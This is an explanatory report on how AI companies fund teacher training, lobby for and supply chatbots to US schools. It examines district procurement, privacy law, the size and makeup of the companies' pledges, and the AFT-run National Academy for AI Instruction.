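# How AI companies fund, lobby for and train teachers in the use of AI in schools

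## How schools get their technology, and why AI companies want to be there

Since mid-2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to get their AI chatbots (Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, respectively) into schools. These programs answer typed requests in ordinary language and can draft a quiz for a teacher or an essay for a pupil. The companies have paid for teacher training, given schools free accounts and backed laws that promote AI teaching. Much of this has happened in American K-12 schools (kindergarten through high school, ages about 5 to 18). The customer there is usually the school district, the local public body that runs a group of schools and signs their technology contracts.

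In *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*, a New York Times article of 2 January, Singer (2026) reported that governments around the world were hurrying chatbots into schools, with agreements in the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and El Salvador in the previous two months. In Florida, Miami-Dade County, the country's third-largest school district, had rolled out Gemini for more than 100,000 high school students, and neighboring Broward County had given Copilot to thousands of teachers and staff. Technology executives argued that the tools would save teachers time, fit lessons to each child and prepare young people for an economy full of AI. Singer also noted that teachers had few rigorous studies to guide them, and Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, told her that the field still had to figure out what was working.

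On 21 January, Axios' *Anthropic, Google and Microsoft fight to win teachers* called the classroom the next major AI battleground, citing three announcements from a single week. Microsoft offered free AI training and premium software to educators and college students. Anthropic promised tools and training to more than 100,000 educators in 63 countries through Teach For All, an international education network. Google added practice tests for the SAT college entrance exam to Gemini, along with writing feedback through the online tutoring organisation Khan Academy.

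"Youth habits drive markets," Tammy Wincup, who runs Securly, a company that sells online-safety services to schools, told Axios. She thinks most AI companies want both better education and loyal customers. Singer made the argument at more length that September in *Understanding the tech giants' oversized influence in American schools*, an interview about her book on the subject for the public radio show Fresh Air. She said a company that wants customers for life can go after young children directly or go after the teachers who will introduce its product to them. She traced the idea to Apple. In the early 1980s, Steve Jobs lobbied Congress for a tax break on computers that manufacturers gave to schools. Congress didn't pass it, but California did, and Apple then gave a computer to nearly every school in the state. Part of the business case was that children would ask their parents to buy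 one.

It is harder to say how well this works with chatbots. Neither Wincup nor Singer gives a figure for how many pupils keep using their school's brand as adults, and switching chatbots is much easier than replacing a family's computers. Still, a customer who stays for decades is valuable enough to justify giving away a lot of software, so a company doesn't need to keep every pupil.

### What a district pays for and what comes free

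American public schools spend more than $30 billion a year on hardware and software, according to Singer. Much of what they buy is devices. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a report for district technology leaders, describes a device for every pupil as nearly universal at all grade levels. A district with a laptop for every child also needs software to keep track of the laptops and lock them down during tests. Singer put the price of such a service at around $12 per child per year, or $1.2 million a year for a district of 100,000 pupils. Districts also buy teaching software, such as maths apps.

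Schools also get some things for free. A district that uses Google's school apps gets Gemini with them. Technology companies often fund or run teacher training, and they supply ready-made lessons on spreadsheets, presentations, data analysis and coding.

Districts formally decide what to buy, but the people who influence the decision mostly work in school buildings. Tech & Learning's *The State of School Purchasing Report (2026)*, which offers advice to vendors, ranks building-level administrators such as principals as the top purchasing influencers, at 61%. Teaching staff come next at 59%, followed by instructional directors (54%), technology directors (52%), superintendents, who are the districts' chief executives (46%), school board members (24%) and parents (15%). If those numbers are roughly right, a company with a limited budget should spend it on teachers and principals, and AI companies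 have largely done so.

A district can sign some contracts without a school board vote. Education Week (2019) described one district whose procurement officer could sign contracts above $100 himself if they stayed under the state's bidding threshold, the sum above which a district must invite competing offers. He sent the board periodic summaries, on the reasoning that waiting for a vote on each purchase would bog everything down. A free chatbot falls below any such threshold.

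Vetting is another check, besides price. Staff normally get time to evaluate a new online service before pupils can use it, according to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026). Most schools now have a process for vetting free tools as well, according to *School IT Officials Worried About AI Adoption, Cybersecurity* (EdSurge, 2026). But schools often rely on the vendor's own data because they can't review the software themselves. Kim Whitman of the campaign group Smartphone Free Childhood US told EdSurge that nobody was confirming the products were "safe, effective and legal", and that no district IT director could possibly do it.

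Paying for a product doesn't solve this. Education Week (2026) recounted that Los Angeles spent $3 million on a chatbot from AllHere, a company that later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faced fraud charges. State agencies have started to issue guidance for schools. Pennsylvania's education department, for example, tells schools to find out who controls the data they enter into an AI tool and to assess whether the tool improves pupils' performance.

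Companies can also save districts money by training teachers for free, an offer that is easy to accept when funding is uncertain. EdWeek Market Brief found that many districts expected to maintain or increase their spending on professional development (training for working teachers) in 2026-27, while the future of the federal grants that often pay for it was in doubt.

### Google districts, Microsoft districts and everyone else

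American school officials often describe their district as "a Google district" or "a Microsoft district", or, in wealthier suburbs, an Apple one. One company supplies the accounts, the apps and often the laptops' operating system, so its new products fit with what the schools already use. Switching suppliers is hard because it means retraining staff who are used to the old system, moving years of documents and perhaps buying new laptops. This difficulty is usually called lock-in.

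Google is the strongest of the established suppliers. Its Chromebooks are the most widely used student laptops, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026). The company says 150 million students and teachers worldwide use Google Classroom, where teachers set and collect work.

In August 2026, Google added a Gemini tab to Classroom for pupils of all ages, where previously only those aged 18 and over had it. No district had to sign anything. According to Google's notice to administrators (Google, 2026), the tab was on by default wherever a district had already allowed its students to use Gemini or the company's study tool, Gemini Notebook. It stayed off where administrators had switched Gemini in Classroom off. Michael Martin, a high school principal in Plymouth, Ohio, told Jiang that he learned of the change from a news story. Google replied that it had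 announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn the feature off at any time. Only a company whose software schools already use can add a chatbot this way, without a district noticing.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which Singer calls newcomers, have no established school software to which they can add AI tools, so they try to reach schools through teachers. OpenAI has made deals with individual districts, large and small, under which it trains teachers and lets them use a school version of ChatGPT free for about the first year. Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers with online lessons that teachers can sign up for directly. SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026) gives the launch date as 14 July 2026. Both companies also joined Microsoft in funding the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre run by the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest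 teachers' union.

The division between the two groups isn't strict, since Microsoft, an established supplier, has paid for the same academy as the newcomers. Existing contracts also aren't the only factor in what schools choose. Miami-Dade compared several brands of chatbot before choosing Gemini.

### School editions, and who gets to use them

Districts usually provide a school edition of a chatbot, which is much the same product under different terms. The main difference is in how the company uses data. OpenAI does not train its models on what teachers and students type into ChatGPT Edu, its edition for schools and universities, and Singer adds that this edition has stronger safeguards than the consumer product. Google made the same promise about training when it opened Gemini to teenagers' school accounts in June 2024, as THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom*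 (2024) reported.

School editions also give districts administrative controls. An administrator can turn Gemini on or off for the whole district or for one group of accounts, so a district that wants to block it for everyone under 18 has to put those pupils in a separate group and turn it off there. Administrators can also review past conversations. A "temporary" chat disappears from the user's own history, but Google (2026) tells schools in its June launch guide that they can still retrieve it from the company's archive.

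These controls let a district decide who has the chatbot, but give it much less say over what the chatbot does with pupils. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for children, found that Gemini's school edition treats a sixth grader (about 11 years old) the same as a pupil about to finish high school. Pupils can easily leave its Guided Learning mode, and the chatbot will then write a full essay on request. Once Gemini is on, administrators cannot stop pupils from discussing personal or mental health problems with it.

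Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between teacher-facing and student-facing AI. Teacher-facing tools are for staff, who might use them to plan lessons or write quizzes. Student-facing tools are for pupils to use themselves. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) gives the examples of chatbots and tutors that respond to prompts. Some uses combine features of both. In a Miami-Dade English class that Singer visited, the teacher gave Gemini a marking guide, pupils wrote short essays on free will and destiny, and Gemini gave them immediate feedback on whether their evidence supported their thesis. The teacher still read every essay herself. A ban on student-facing AI would presumably cover this use, because the feedback went directly to pupils.

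The companies differ on which pupils may use their chatbots. According to Jiang, on 1 September 2026 Gemini was the only chatbot available to pupils of every age. Copilot was off by default for school pupils, and a district could turn it on only for those aged 13 and over. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excluded students, and its ChatGPT for teenagers ran on personal accounts outside the district's control. Anthropic barred minors from using Claude.

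The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), the federal law on the privacy of student records, limits what student information schools can share under these contracts. It applies to schools that take federal money. Parents have the right to see their child's records and ask for corrections, and a school generally needs their written consent before it discloses information that identifies the child. These rights pass to the student at 18. An exception that is important for software lets a school share records without consent with a company that does work the school would otherwise do itself, as long as the school keeps control over how the company uses the records.

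FERPA is a law about records, so it doesn't set a minimum age for using a chatbot or require that the chatbot teach anything. Its protection of records is also weak. Axios noted that the protection can end after graduation, for example when students convert their school Google accounts into personal ones. The penalty for a violation is the loss of federal funding, but Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said the law "has been enforced exactly zero times". The penalty would also fall on the school, so the company is restrained mostly by the promises in its contract.

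### From bans to adoption

Many school districts resisted AI at first. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). New York was worried about cheating, and Education Week (2023) reported that the city put ChatGPT on the same restricted list as Netflix and Roblox. By May 2023, the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, had reversed course. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, Banks (2023) attributed the ban to "knee-jerk fear" and said the district was now determined to embrace the technology's potential, because students would need to understand generative AI, which produces text and images on request, in their working lives. Los Angeles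 was considering looser rules by August 2023. In January 2026, Axios described the general resistance as giving way, and AI companies had offers ready for schools. By September 2026, New York and Los Angeles were restricting AI again.

### Timeline from July 2025

- **July 2025:** The American Federation of Teachers announces its academy, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **November–December 2025:** Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI feature in school agreements in the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and El Salvador.
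- **2 January 2026:** The New York Times publishes Singer's article on the spread of chatbots in schools.
- **15–21 January 2026:** Microsoft, Anthropic and Google announce new education offers within a week.
- **23 February 2026:** Google offers free AI training to all 6 million US educators.
- **14 July 2026:** Anthropic launches Claude for Teachers.
- **15 July 2026:** PBS's *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (2026) covers Common Sense Media's tests of Google's AI search.
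- **10 August 2026:** Google begins opening Gemini in Classroom to pupils of all ages.
- **2 September 2026:** New York City bans student-facing AI through eighth grade, and Los Angeles announces a one-year moratorium for all pupils.
- **September 2026:** Microsoft agrees privacy standards with the teachers' union, to apply from 1 November, according to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026).
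- **3 November 2026:** Google says it will turn Gemini off by default for K-12 pupils and tie their access to Search to its AI tools, as ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) reports.
- **16 November 2026:** By this date Los Angeles has disabled the AI summaries in Google searches on school devices.

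## How much the companies have pledged, and what the figures count

The two biggest pledges come from established suppliers of school software. In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) promised to donate more than $4 billion over five years, and in August Google promised $1 billion over three. Both totals include non-cash contributions, and only part of each is for schools. The pledges specifically for training American schoolteachers total tens of millions of dollars.

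Microsoft's pledge consists of "cash and AI and cloud technology" for K-12 schools, community and technical colleges, and nonprofits around the world. A new unit, Microsoft Elevate, runs it and has about 300 employees, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A week after layoffs linked to AI cost, Microsoft pledges $4B*. Elevate succeeds the company's charitable arm, Microsoft Philanthropies, but also sells to schools, colleges and nonprofits, so it can give a district some software and sell it more. Microsoft says it will put a share of Elevate's profits back into nonprofit programmes.

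Google described its $1 billion as funding for American education, including AI literacy programmes, research and cloud computing (the use of Google's computers over the internet). Cai, in *Google commits US$1bn for AI training at US universities*, reported that the recipients were higher education institutions and nonprofits. The figure also included the value of paid AI tools that Google would give to college students. At a White House event in September 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said $150 million of the $1 billion would go to grants for AI education and "digital wellbeing" (*CEO Sundar Pichai's remarks at the White House AI Education Taskforce*, 2025).

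The newcomers have pledged far less to American schools. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) reports contributions to the American Federation of Teachers that total $23 million, more than half of it from Microsoft. Microsoft also gave the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, $325,000 to develop online AI courses.

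In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation together pledged a much larger sum, $200 million, for AI projects in health, education and other areas, according to NextBillion's *Anthropic, Gates Foundation Launch $200 Million Partnership for AI* (2026). GRIP's *Gates Foundation expands AI partnerships across health, education, and development* explains that the foundation's partnerships with AI companies focus on low- and middle-income countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa. American schools will therefore probably receive little of this money.

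Microsoft has made further promises in 2026. Elevate for Educators offers teachers free membership, courses and credentials, but *Microsoft Joins Other Companies in Trying to Fill AI Training Gap* (Langreo, 2026) gives no dollar value for it. In March the company promised nonprofits more than $5 billion in "discounts, donations, and grants" over the next year (Microsoft, *Empowering the nonprofit sector to meet tomorrow’s challenges*, 2026).

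| Company | Date | Headline sum | Period | Form | Recipients | Payments so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Elevate) | July 2025 | More than $4 billion | 5 years | Cash, AI and cloud technology | K-12 schools, community and technical colleges, nonprofits worldwide | No total in Microsoft's impact summary |
| Google | August 2025 | $1 billion | 3 years | Grants, research funding, cloud computing, paid AI tools | Mainly US colleges and nonprofits | Total unclear; $150 million earmarked for grants |
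| Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | July 2025 | $23 million | 5 years for Microsoft's part | Cash and technical resources | American Federation of Teachers | Total unclear |
| Microsoft | September 2025 | $325,000 | Not given | Grant | National Education Association | Provided by October 2025 |
| Microsoft (Elevate for Educators) | Early 2026 | None given | Year-round membership | Training places and credentials | Teachers and schools | Not applicable |
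| Microsoft | March 2026 | More than $5 billion | 1 year | Discounts, donations and grants | Nonprofits | A forecast when announced |
| Anthropic, with the Gates Foundation | May 2026 | $200 million | Not given | Not given | Health, education and other projects | Total unclear |

Adding up the third column would give a meaningless total. Microsoft's share of the $23 million is also part of its $4 billion, and its two largest figures probably overlap, since both include donations to nonprofits.

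### How a headline figure grows

Microsoft and Google didn't explain how they calculated the figures when they announced their pledges, but a hypothetical example shows how a company can reach a very large number. If a company gives a million students a chatbot subscription that it sells for $200 a year, the gift is worth $200 million a year at list price, the price a paying customer sees. A five-year pledge would total $1 billion.

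If 200,000 of those students are in K-12 schools and the others are in college or job training, the schools' share is $200 million. If the company then adds $10 million in cash for teacher training, it can announce a $1.01 billion commitment to education, of which only about 1% is cash.

List price is a fair value for the software when a college was about to buy the subscriptions, because the college saves that much. Giving subscriptions away also costs the company money, since every chatbot answer uses computing time. But many students would never have paid for a subscription. They would have used the free version, so the gift is worth only what the better version adds for them.

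Google gave college students who signed up by 6 October 2025 a 12-month subscription to Google AI Pro, a paid package that includes a more capable Gemini. The value of that gift depends on how many students signed up, which Google couldn't have known when it announced the $1 billion in August. The company must have either used an estimate or chosen a total first and planned to give enough to reach it.

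A headline sum also leaves out anything the company gets in return. Teachers in the training programme that Anthropic announced in January 2026 can give feedback that helps shape Claude, Axios reported. Elizabeth Kelly, who heads the company's work on beneficial uses of AI, called them "co-architects". Their feedback is product research for Anthropic, though it may well also make the product better for schools.

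### Discounts, years and existing giving

Microsoft's figures depend heavily on what the company counts. Its pledge of $4 billion over five years averages $800 million a year. Yet in the year to June 2024, before Elevate existed, the company provided nonprofits with $4.7 billion in "donated and discounted technology", according to Microsoft's *Annual Report 2024* (2024). In March 2026 it promised more than $5 billion in a single year.

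Microsoft's figure for one year of giving, $5 billion, is larger than its five-year pledge of $4 billion, probably because the one-year figure includes discounts. If a nonprofit pays $40 for software with a list price of $100, Microsoft can record $60 of support while still making a sale. Microsoft described the Elevate pledge as donations, which is a stricter test, so the $4 billion is probably the more meaningful number.

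Given the earlier figures, it is also unclear how much of the $4 billion is new. Microsoft was already giving technology away, and Elevate took over that work. When Microsoft announced the pledge, it didn't say how much it would have donated anyway. If it would have donated, say, $600 million a year, the pledge adds $200 million a year, or $1 billion over the whole period, which is a quarter of the amount pledged.

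The companies' pledges are hard to compare because they cover different time periods. TechRadar's *Google is spending $1 billion on boosting AI training at US universities* described Microsoft's scheme as similar to Google's "but at 4x the value". Per year, Google's pledge is about $333 million and Microsoft's is $800 million, or 2.4 times as much. The ratio for American education alone would be lower, because Google's pledge is for the United States and Microsoft's is for the whole world.

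### Who counts as education

Colleges and job training take up a large part of both pledges. Google's pledge was mostly for higher education from the start. Its main new programme, the AI for Education Accelerator, offers college students free AI training and career certificates. The programme had more than 100 colleges and universities when Google announced it, 200 a month later, and now has over 500, according to Google's *Expanding economic opportunities for everyone*.

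The two grants that Pichai named at the White House show how wide the category is. Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science teaching in schools, was to get $3 million to rework its curriculum and add AI features. The Flourish Fund was to get $2 million to support nonprofits that help young people leaving foster care prepare for work. The second grant may be an excellent use of the money, but few people would expect $1 billion for AI education to include it. Together the grants are about 3% of the $150 million earmarked for grants and 0.5% of the $1 billion.

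It isn't clear whether the $1 billion includes Google's offer of Gemini for Education to every American high school. Gecker lists the free access as part of the commitment, but Pichai mentioned it separately in his speech, just before he discussed the money. Google had already made Gemini for Education free to schools and universities around the world, so the offer would add nothing to the total unless Google valued it by something other than list price, perhaps by what it costs to run.

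When Microsoft announced its $4 billion pledge, it did not say how it would divide the money among the three groups of recipients. An even split would give K-12 schools about $1.3 billion, or $267 million a year worldwide. Their actual share could be much higher or lower.

### The union grant inside the $4 billion

Microsoft is giving the American Federation of Teachers $12.5 million over five years. Gecker reports that this grant is part of the $4 billion, so it isn't an extra gift on top. The calculation is simple:

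$12.5 million ÷ $4,000 million = 0.0031, or about 0.3%.

Microsoft's pledge comes to $800 million a year, of which $2.5 million, or $1 in every $320, goes to the union's academy. The two commitments were announced separately, a day apart, so a reader could easily count the academy's $12.5 million twice.

The $4 billion also includes Microsoft's programme for schools in its home state of Washington, announced in October 2025. Most of what the company described is software. School districts and community colleges get Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants, free for three years, and high school students get a package of Microsoft's apps on similar terms, according to the consultancy EY's *Microsoft will provide free Copilot tools to Washington state schools*. The programme also includes consulting grants of $25,000 for up to 10 school districts, or at most $250,000 in total. Microsoft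 (2025) also promised cash grants to help teachers prepare and teach lessons with AI, so the consulting grants may not be the only cash. Still, software provided across a whole state can be worth a great deal at list price even if the grants are small.

Reports about teacher training usually give figures in the millions or tens of millions of dollars, while the companies' announcements give figures in the billions. Both can be accurate, because they count different things. The reports count grants to the organisations that train teachers. Grants to the American Federation of Teachers and the National Education Association total a little over $23 million. The companies' larger totals cover everything they do for education and nonprofits, including software, cloud computing, support for colleges and several years of giving.

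TechRadar's *Microsoft is spending $4 billion to push AI in schools* described the whole pledge as "in cash", which Microsoft never claimed. The Spokesman-Review was closer with "cash, technology and training", but Microsoft's own wording listed only cash and technology.

The union grant can still matter despite its small share. Training costs much less than software at list price, so a modest grant can reach many people. The National Education Association aimed to train at least 10,000 members in a school year with help from its $325,000, which is $32.50 per teacher. Giving a union $12.5 million may have more influence on how teachers use AI than giving away the same amount of software. But it would be wrong to say Microsoft is spending $4 billion on training teachers.

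### The Gates Foundation as a yardstick

The Gates Foundation is a useful comparison because it doesn't sell a chatbot. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion to AI tools for schools, health workers, farmers and others, including $400 million for education. Lake (2026), in *The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools*, reported that the education money would pay for AI tutoring and other work in the United States and abroad.

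The foundation's $400 million is a tenth of Microsoft's headline pledge of $4 billion and less than half of Google's $1 billion. But the foundation has no software of its own to value at list price, so its pledge is presumably almost all money. Google has earmarked $150 million for grants, and on that basis the foundation is giving about 2.7 times as much as Google. The same comparison with Microsoft isn't possible without knowing how much of its $4 billion is cash.

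The foundation isn't entirely separate from the companies, since it works with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its commitment, like theirs, is a promise of future spending. Adding the $200 million partnership with Anthropic to the foundation's later $1 billion could count the foundation's share of the partnership twice.

### What outsiders can check

The foundation's individual grants are much easier to examine than the companies' pledges. Gates Foundation's *Fab AI Foundation* (2026) lists a 29-month grant of $3,999,622, made in July 2026 to an organisation in Geneva, to adapt small, openly available AI models for classrooms in sub-Saharan Africa and to support local education technology firms. The amount is still a commitment, so the record doesn't prove that all of it has been paid, but a journalist could ask the recipient. It would take about a hundred grants of this size to make up $400 million.

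Microsoft's reports are much less specific. The letter to shareholders in Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) repeated the $4 billion figure, this time as money and technology the company would "invest", but didn't divide it between the two. An annual $800 million is less than 0.3% of the company's $281.7 billion revenue that year, so it would be hard to identify in the accounts even if all of it were cash.

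The impact summary on Microsoft's website also states that the company will invest the $4 billion "over the next five years", but gives no amount paid so far. Near the pledge, Microsoft claims to have funded 37,000 nonprofits, which a reader might mistake for progress on it. That figure counts charities chosen by Microsoft employees, which received $263 million in employee donations and matching contributions from the company.

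Google's pledge is slightly easier to examine, because Pichai put a figure on the grants and named two of the recipients. Code.org and the Flourish Fund could confirm whether they received their $5 million. The other $850 million is harder to examine because, while some of it may be cash for research, the rest includes cloud computing and subscriptions whose value depends on Google's own prices and on how many people use them.

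Payments to unions and nonprofits can also appear in the recipients' accounts, since American unions and most larger charities file annual financial reports with the government. Those reports can help confirm a cash grant such as Microsoft's $12.5 million. They don't help with free software for a school district, which may never appear in the district's budget because the district didn't pay for it. Microsoft could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how much cash it pays each year to K-12 schools and the organisations that train their teachers.

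## The teachers' union academy paid for by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced the National Academy for AI Instruction on 8 July 2025, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union has 1.8 million members, including nurses and government employees as well as teachers. Its largest branch, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), represents New York City's teachers and is a partner in the academy.

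### How the union came to the deal

Microsoft was the first of the three companies to work with the unions. In December 2023 it formed a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the federation of American unions to which the AFT belongs, to discuss how AI could take account of workers' needs. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, first met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also in 2023, according to Gecker. The AFT and Microsoft then held joint conferences over two summers. Weingarten said in the AFT's launch announcement that these had "never reached critical mass".

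The idea of an academy came from Roy Bahat, who runs Bloomberg Beta, the venture capital arm of Bloomberg. He is also an educator and a member of the AFT, and the union gave him a seat on the academy's board.

Weingarten later approached OpenAI because she wanted the training to be "agnostic", so that teachers could practise with any company's tools. "We went to them," she told Gecker. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed an agreement with the two unions on 10 June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025).

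Weingarten's account fits OpenAI better than Microsoft, whose involvement grew out of a partnership it announced with the AFL-CIO. Her account also doesn't settle much, because a company looking for a way into schools can gain just as much from a deal that a teachers' union proposed as from one it proposed itself.

The union's executive council endorsed the academy on 22 July in the AFT resolution *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, six weeks after the signing with OpenAI and two weeks after the public launch. Council members may well have discussed the plan earlier, but rejecting it in July would have been embarrassing. Weingarten could cite an older mandate from a general resolution on AI that the union had passed in 2024.

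Weingarten explained the hurry in a launch-day email telling AFT members about the three corporate partners. She wrote that the Trump administration was hostile to public education and had sought a decade-long block on all regulation of AI. "No one is going to help us but us," she added, meaning that the federal government wouldn't pay for the training. *National AI training hub for educators to open* (Rami, 2025) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, compared the academy at its launch event to the New Deal's expansion of access to electricity in the 1930s. The New Deal was a government programme, though, and Weingarten had gone to the companies because she didn't expect the government to provide one.

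### What $57.50 a teacher buys

OpenAI is to give the academy $10 million over the same five years as Microsoft's $12.5 million. OpenAI's contribution includes $8 million in cash. The other $2 million is the value OpenAI puts on the engineering help, computing and technical advice it gives in kind. Anthropic's share is $500,000, about 2% of the total.

Anthropic's figure covers only the first year, an AFT spokesman said in CBS News' report *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to launch AI-training academy*, so the $23 million total combines five years of funding from Microsoft and OpenAI with one year from Anthropic. If Anthropic gave the same amount in each of the five years, the total would rise to $25 million.

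The academy's target is 400,000 educators in five years, about a tenth of the country's teachers. The cost per teacher is easy to work out:

$23,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = $57.50

Without OpenAI's in-kind contribution, the funding comes to $52.50 per teacher. The academy can't spend all of that on teaching, because it also has to pay for premises. The union planned a site of about 20,000 square feet in Manhattan, with AI labs and a podcast studio, and at least two more centres elsewhere by 2030. If the academy spent, say, $5 million of the cash on buildings, it would have $40 left for each teacher.

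This would pay for a webinar or a short workshop, but not for someone to visit a teacher's classroom over several months and help her change how she teaches. The training would also have to be mostly online, because teaching all 400,000 teachers in person, in groups of 50, would take 8,000 workshops, or about 31 every week for five years, holidays included. CBS News reported that all 400,000 would train at the New York site, which would mean training more than 1,500 teachers a week in one building.

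The AFT and OpenAI both promised to "support" 400,000 educators. In Tech & Learning's *AFT Partners With OpenAI For AI Academy*, Rob Weil, who works on education policy at the AFT, promised "a robust virtual program". He said the academy would use Share My Lesson, the union's website for teaching materials, which already had more than 2 million users. An online program and a website with that many users make the target much easier to reach but also less meaningful, because "support" could cover both a teacher who took a long course for credit and one who watched a single recorded webinar.

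The AFT also said that the academy would reach 7.2 million students. That is 18 for each teacher, so the union is counting every pupil of a trained teacher as reached.

### Who controls the courses

The executive council called the academy "AFT-led" and promised educators strong representation on its advisory and decision-making bodies. In the launch announcement, which was vaguer, the union said it would run the academy with "a coalition of public and private stakeholders", which could include the companies. The union named Bahat as a director but didn't name the rest of the board or rule out seats for the funders.

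The terms for the courses are clearer. Gecker reported that educators design and lead the sessions, which include tools from several companies, and that the union owns the materials. This ownership lets the AFT keep teaching a course, or rewrite it, if a company withdraws. On its website, the National Academy for AI Instruction tells worried members that the AFT has "full control over content and messaging".

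John Holleran, an AFT member who teaches at the academy, told a panel of education journalists that the companies play no part in developing the course content. Their representatives sometimes come by to answer questions and collect feedback, he said, according to Buyinza's (2026) article for the union, *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation's Classrooms?* Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum, Sparks (2026) reported in *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*. She was publicly criticising the technology industry by then, which makes her claim a little more convincing. But she and Holleran both work for the union or its academy, and an outside review of the course materials would be better evidence.

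The companies can also reach teachers without writing the courses. OpenAI promised educators and course developers priority access to its technology and credits for building their own tools on its models. It also promised technical help to connect AI tools to the academy's learning platform and to schools' own systems. Connecting tools to schools' systems goes well beyond teacher training and could make it harder for a school to switch suppliers.

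The academy's page on the union's Share My Lesson website, *National Academy for AI Instruction*, offers "learning paths" from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the union's own guidance. So "full control" presumably means that the AFT decides what to include, even though some of the material comes from the companies.

Teachers may gain some influence over the products in return. Weil described rooms where they could work on ideas with developers. *United States* (2025), an article by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, went further and said teachers would "co-design tools".

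### A Saturday in San Antonio

On Saturday 27 September 2025, about 50 teachers from the Northside Independent School District, the largest in San Antonio, Texas, attended a three-hour workshop in the city. Gecker, reporting for the Associated Press, described it as an AFT training, but it appears as "a Microsoft AI skilling event" in a photo caption with her article.

Kathleen Torregrossa, the trainer, opened by acknowledging that many teachers want nothing to do with AI. She told the teachers that their main job was to prepare children for the future and that AI, "like it or not, is part of our world". They saw AI mark classwork instantly and turn lesson plans into podcasts and online storybooks. Then they generated their own lesson plans with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and two education products, Khanmigo and Colorín Colorado.

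Gabriela Aguirre, who teaches first grade (children of about 6) in English and Spanish, left with a plan to make illustrated vocabulary cards in both languages. Celeste Simone, who teaches middle school pupils still learning English, said of using a chatbot, "I don't think I could go back." She said she can ask it to rewrite a hard passage at each pupil's reading level, translate it into Spanish or Pashto, or make a storybook whose characters have her pupils' names, all of which would have taken her hours by hand.

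These are good uses, and they are believable because the teachers described their own classes. They also raise problems that would be hard to address in three hours. For example, a teacher who can't read Pashto can't tell whether the translation is right.

One high school English teacher asked, "Are we going to be replaced with AI?" On its website, the academy answers "Absolutely not", because the AFT is committed to making sure AI supports educators. But the union doesn't decide how many teachers a district employs. Labour contracts would give its members firmer protection, and the AFT's branch in St. Paul, Minnesota, recently added language on AI to its contract.

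The tools used in San Antonio support Weingarten's claim that the training doesn't favour the funders. Teachers used Gemini, although Google had given the academy nothing, and the tools Gecker listed didn't include Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the funders.

At a workshop in Manhattan that July, the day before the union announced the academy, Microsoft representatives presented Copilot to about 200 teachers and had them use it to write emails to parents and adapt lesson plans, according to The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn*. The teachers also watched a cartoon explainer from the education division of Minecraft, a video game that Microsoft owns. The article summarises reporting by Singer, who attended and was reminded of the seminars that drug companies hold for doctors. If the academy replaced sessions like this with ones like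 San Antonio's, it made the training less of a sales pitch for one product.

### Building agents in New York

By March 2026, the academy had moved on to harder material. About 50 teachers met in New York on 18 March to build AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps with less supervision than a chatbot needs. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) describes Jing Liang Guan, a Brooklyn science teacher who wanted an agent that would look for gaps and confusing wording in lessons he had already written. Others built agents to write letters to parents that followed district and union rules.

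Seth Reznik, a team leader at Microsoft Elevate, told Sparks that an agent can be more reliable than an ordinary chatbot because the teacher limits the sources it works from, making it less likely to make things up or give a shallow answer. Sparks wrote that the academy's teachers train other teachers "with limited support from developers", which seems fair for an event where teachers were the instructors and someone from Microsoft was on hand.

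The hardest question that day was about privacy. Yasheema Cook, who teaches 12th graders with disabilities, was building agents to help write and monitor her pupils' individualized education programs, which set out each pupil's goals and support. An agent gives better advice when it has more information about a pupil, but that information could identify the pupil. New York City's schools had not yet issued the AI guidance planned for that month, and teachers said they couldn't always tell what data might identify a pupil.

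Teachers can partly protect a child's privacy by leaving out the child's name. Amelia Vance runs the Public Interest Privacy Center, a nonprofit that helps educators protect student data. When the academy launched, she told Klein (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*, that a teacher can ask for five reading goals for a fifth grader with dyslexia instead of a plan for a named child. This works well for a single request but less well for Cook, who wanted to use her pupils' daily progress to adjust lessons during the week, because a detailed record can identify a child in a small class even without a name.

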